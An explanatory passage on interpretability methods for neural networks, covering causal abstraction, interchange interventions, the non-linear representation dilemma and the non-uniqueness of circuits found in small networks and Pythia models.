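$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{swaps after which the network's output matches the account's}}{\text{all swaps tested}}$$

If 930 of 1,000 swaps match, the score is 93%. A swap between two runs on the same input changes nothing, so a score based only on such swaps would measure how often the account gives the network's ordinary output.

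### A story that fits every output

An account can get every ordinary output right and still describe the wrong steps. Geiger and colleagues give the example of a small network that finds the larger of two positive numbers:

$$y_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \quad y_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1), \quad y_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \quad z = \tfrac{1}{2}(y_1 + y_2 + y_3)$$

For 7 and 4, the three neurons have activations of 3, 0 and 11, and the output is 7. Geiger and colleagues present it as a correct simplification that $y_1$ and $y_2$ record which number is larger, and that the network then outputs that number. But this account predicts the wrong output when activations from one run are inserted into another. In a run on 2 and 9, $y_1$ is 0 and $y_2$ is 7. If someone inserts these values while the network processes 7 and 4, then under this account the second number is now recorded as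 the larger one, so the output should be 4, but the network outputs $(0 + 7 + 11)/2 = 9$.

The network adds the difference between the two numbers to their sum and halves the result, without ever selecting one of them. This account predicts the 9.

### Searching for the right directions

In this example each variable has its own neurons, but trained networks often spread a variable over neurons that also carry other variables. Researchers can then rotate a layer's activations before the swap, so that a variable can correspond to a direction in the space of activations. A method called distributed alignment search trains the rotation to make the network's outputs after swaps match the account's as often as possible.

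One test case is a puzzle psychologists have used with children and apes. Someone sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. The obvious method is to check each pair for a match and then compare the results. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, by Geiger, Harding and Icard, researchers couldn't find these checks in any sets of neurons in a trained network, but found them after rotating the coordinates of its activation space.

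The search has a drawback, because the researcher is now training something to make the account succeed. A rotation is a fairly simple map, but this becomes a problem when researchers allow more complicated ones.

### Matching an algorithm to an untrained network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the map between network and algorithm can be arbitrarily complex, any network that solves a task can be perfectly matched to any algorithm for that task. The proof's two main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different states in each layer, so no information about the input is lost, and that for every possible output, each layer has some state that leads to it. A complex enough map can then read the input from the state, run the algorithm itself, and insert whatever state makes the network give the required answer.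 A perfect match therefore doesn't show that the network carries out the algorithm's steps, because the map may be carrying them out.

The proof also assumes that the network can do the task, but in experiments Sutter and colleagues got high scores even when it couldn't. On the puzzle with two pairs, a flexible map reached over 80% accuracy with a network whose weights were still random, where guessing would give about 50%. In the trained network, rotations had worked much better in the first layer than in the third, which seemed to show where the steps take place. With the flexible map, the scores were close to perfect in every layer, so they no longer suggested a location.

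They repeated this with Pythia, a family of open language models, on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The right continuation is "Juana". The proposed algorithm first records the order of the names and then uses it to pick one. Models with 160 and 410 million weights learned the task, but those with 31 and 70 million did not. Flexible maps matched the algorithm perfectly to untrained models of all four sizes.

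In practice, the maps could not match everything. An account in which the network copies the first object and then computes the answer in one step stayed at around 50% on the puzzle. Sutter and colleagues suspect their map was too small for it. But passing a test that an untrained network can also pass is no evidence that a trained network follows the algorithm. Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss variables that a network stores in a more complicated way, while those who allow any map can confirm any account.

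### 85 circuits for one logic gate

A second problem remains even when the map is simple. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for every explanation that passes the field's usual tests, in networks small enough to check them all. Their main example had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed "exactly one of the two", known as XOR. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler gates, including these two:

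| $a$ | $b$ | At least one | Not both | Both conditions hold | Only $a$ | Only $b$ | Either condition holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | **0** | 0 | 0 | **0** |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | **1** | 0 | 1 | **1** |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | **1** | 1 | 0 | **1** |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | **0** | 0 | 0 | **0** |

The outputs are the same, but the intermediate results differ.

Méloux and colleagues removed different sets of neurons and connections and found 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. They then assigned a logic gate to each neuron in a circuit, in every way consistent with the neuron's activations, and found an average of about 536 interpretations per circuit. In a separate search, they started from two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of neurons that scored 100% on interchange interventions. They found 159 matches, including some for each algorithm.

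As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings per network rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one reading, and choosing the simplest explanation didn't single one out either.

These totals overstate the disagreement somewhat, since two explanations count as different even if they propose the same algorithm but place it in different neurons. XOR also has only four combinations of inputs, which leaves few chances to rule out a wrong explanation. Networks that had to compute several gates at once allowed fewer explanations, though the decline stopped at about four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

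### Many circuits in language models

Researchers can't list all the circuits in a language model, but they can check whether the ones they find are consistent with each other. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion weights. The task was always to copy a sequence, so after "A B C D … A B C" the model should output "D". Only the tokens in the sequence varied, from very common to rare.

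The circuits for common and rare tokens had different connections, but connections found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, the connections that most groups shared recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated searches with equally common tokens also gave different circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the differences come from the search, which picks one of many interchangeable circuits for the same computation, and not from specialisation. As a check, they trained small transformers that used different parts for two rules, and their method detected the difference.

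This doesn't seem to hold generally. If it did, non-uniqueness would be a problem for wiring diagrams but not for accounts of what the wiring computes. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) compared circuits from different but defensible choices of analysis and found that they could not replace one another.

The same question applies to groups of neurons. Cammarata's essay on readable neurons describes a two-step question for which Qwen3-32B's intermediate answer is "Simba" and its final answer is "Scar". Removing 18 neurons related to *The Lion King* makes it answer "Simba". Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, ran similar experiments on three smaller models with groups of 12 neurons, and tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. Copying in the activations that the neurons had on the first step's question made the models prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of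 32 cases. The full group of 12 was rarely needed. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common were each enough to change the preference.

Another of Yavuz's experiments supports swapping activations rather than setting them to zero. Zeroing 12 selected neurons reduced a model's preference for the right capital by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons made almost no difference. But replacing the selected neurons' activations with those from questions about other capitals also had almost no effect. The neurons were nearly as active for one country as for another, so they supplied something the model needed, but not information about which capital to name. From the zeroing result alone, most researchers would have concluded that the group helps to recall the capital.

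### Allowing only simple maps

The most common reply to Sutter and colleagues is to restrict the map. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), for example, accepts that several maps can connect the same network and account, but requires them to be linear where they translate activations. Results from the Pythia model with 410 million weights give this some support. An eight-layer map scored almost perfectly at every stage of training, while a linear map's score rose roughly as the model learned the task, as it should if the test measures something about the model. But Sutter and colleagues, who share the intuition behind this restriction, say they can't justify it formally. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy.

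The case for linear maps is partly empirical. Geiger, Harding and Icard wrote in 2025 that they knew of no pretrained large language model that stores a variable of this kind non-linearly. But some small recurrent networks do store variables this way. When trained to repeat a sequence, they store each symbol's position in the length of a vector and its identity in the vector's direction.

Even a rotation can be too permissive, as the network that adds three numbers shows. Suppose one of its layers just holds copies of $a$, $b$ and $c$, and nothing has been added yet. A researcher can rotate this layer so that its coordinates are

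$$\frac{a+b}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad \frac{a-b}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad c$$

Copying the first rotated coordinate from a run on (4, 5, 6) into a run on (1, 2, 3) changes the stored numbers to (4, 5, 3), and the network outputs 12. Such swaps give the predicted output for every pair of inputs, so the account that the network has computed $a + b$ scores 100% at this layer, even though the layer has computed nothing. A different rotation gives $b + c$ the same score. The swaps show that the final answer depends on $a$ and $b$ only through their sum, but not that the network adds them first.

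### When does a system really compute something?

Long before language models, the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that, on a loose enough definition of running a program, almost any physical object runs almost any program, because someone can always pair the object's successive states with the program's. Others replied that the pairing must also preserve cause and effect, so that changing one of the object's states has the effect the program specifies. Geiger, Harding and Icard make this precise with a principle they call "no computation without abstraction", which holds that a system carries out a computation only if the computation is a causal abstraction of the system, possibly after redescribing the system's variables, for instance by a rotation.

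They recognise that Sutter and colleagues' proof revives the old objection, since it implies that every network that solves a task implements nearly every algorithm for it. They first accept much of this. With a valid map, an experimenter can work out how to change the network so that it behaves as if a variable in the account had changed, and such control is much of what people want from a causal explanation. In practice, these changes may be too complicated for anyone to find or carry out.

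They then give an example that tests this tolerance. A circuit for the puzzle with two pairs could check whether the first pair matches and work out the final answer directly from all four objects, without ever checking the second pair. Yet someone can define a variable that is true exactly when the first check and the final answer agree, which is also exactly when the second pair matches. With suitably elaborate interventions that rewire parts of the circuit, the account "check both pairs, then compare" passes every test.

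This account seems flawed because it would be a poor guide to new cases. A child who really checks each pair for sameness should still cope when arrows replace the faces in the second pair, but we have no reason to expect this of the circuit. Geiger, Harding and Icard therefore want explanations to predict behaviour on inputs other than those used to find them. They cite a study in which variables located with linear maps helped predict whether a language model would get unfamiliar versions of a task right, such as comparing prices in Turkish lira.

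This demand also rules out at least some imposed accounts. When Sutter and colleagues tested their flexible map on sentences with names it had not seen in training, its accuracy was low. It had worked on new sentences with familiar names, so the new inputs have to differ from the training data in a way that matters.

### One true account or several

Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that each network has a single ideal explanation, made up of the steps the network actually takes. On this view, the many circuits found for XOR show a weakness in the tests. But Méloux and colleagues also checked intermediate values, and thousands of interpretations passed.

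Méloux and colleagues leave open whether a unique explanation is achievable. Lagrange's and Hamilton's formulations of classical mechanics start from different basic quantities but make the same predictions, so physicists don't have to choose between them. Similarly, researchers who want only to predict or control a network can accept any account that lets them do that. But the choice matters once someone changes the network. An engineer who prunes the neurons outside one of the 85 circuits will keep XOR intact but may destroy another circuit, and a colleague's explanation based on that circuit would then no longer hold.

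### What a chip's documents settle

Mathematically, a processor has the same problems. With a complicated enough map, someone could match the 6502's voltages to almost any program. No one takes such maps seriously, because the designers documented which wires carry which bit and that a high voltage means 1. For a trained network, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi put it, "No human wrote the blueprint", so there are no such documents.

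The chip would still be an adder, though, if every copy of the documents were lost. The map they contain is good because it is short, assigns each bit to a definite wire, and works for every combination of inputs, including those no one considered when drawing it. Researchers can look for a map with the same properties for a neural network, but they can't assume one exists.

### Which views have most to lose

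A rival circuit that passes the same tests is most damaging to the view that features and circuits are the right unit, because supporters of that view claim to recover a network's own variables and steps. It also weakens explanatory optimism, since people might fully understand an account that doesn't match how the network works.

The proof about flexible maps doesn't apply to researchers who interpret single neurons, because they don't train a map. Yavuz's interchangeable subsets are a problem for them, at least when they claim that a particular group of neurons produced an answer. Representation engineers can accept that several directions all work, as long as they claim only to detect or control a behaviour.

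Dennett judges explanations in terms of beliefs and goals by how well they predict, so he doesn't need a map from activations to beliefs, but Chalmers needs one for his thought log. A flexible enough map might produce a sensible-looking log even from a network with random weights, so anyone building such a log should first test the method on untrained networks. People who choose the level of explanation to suit the question are least affected, because they expected to use several accounts anyway.

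### Accounts that are only roughly right

Few accounts of a trained network will match the network's behavior under every swap. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) says the practical aim for large models is approximate causal abstraction, which allows some mismatch. Programmers call a simplification leaky if details it was meant to hide sometimes affect the result.

Geiger and colleagues show how to measure a leak, using an account of addition that keeps only the tens. For 17 + 25, it adds 10 and 20 and gets 30. The true sum is 42, which becomes 40 when only the tens are kept, so the account is off by 10. This happens whenever the last digits add up to 10 or more, as they do for 45 of the 100 possible pairs. The average error is therefore 4.5.

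Such an account is still useful for a quick estimate, especially to someone who knows about the carry and so can tell when to check the last digits. An accuracy score doesn't show when an account fails. If an account of a language model passes 93% of swaps, its failures could be random, or they could include every request of one dangerous kind. Some theorists therefore measure an approximate abstraction by its largest error instead of its average error. For the account that keeps only the tens, the largest error is 10.
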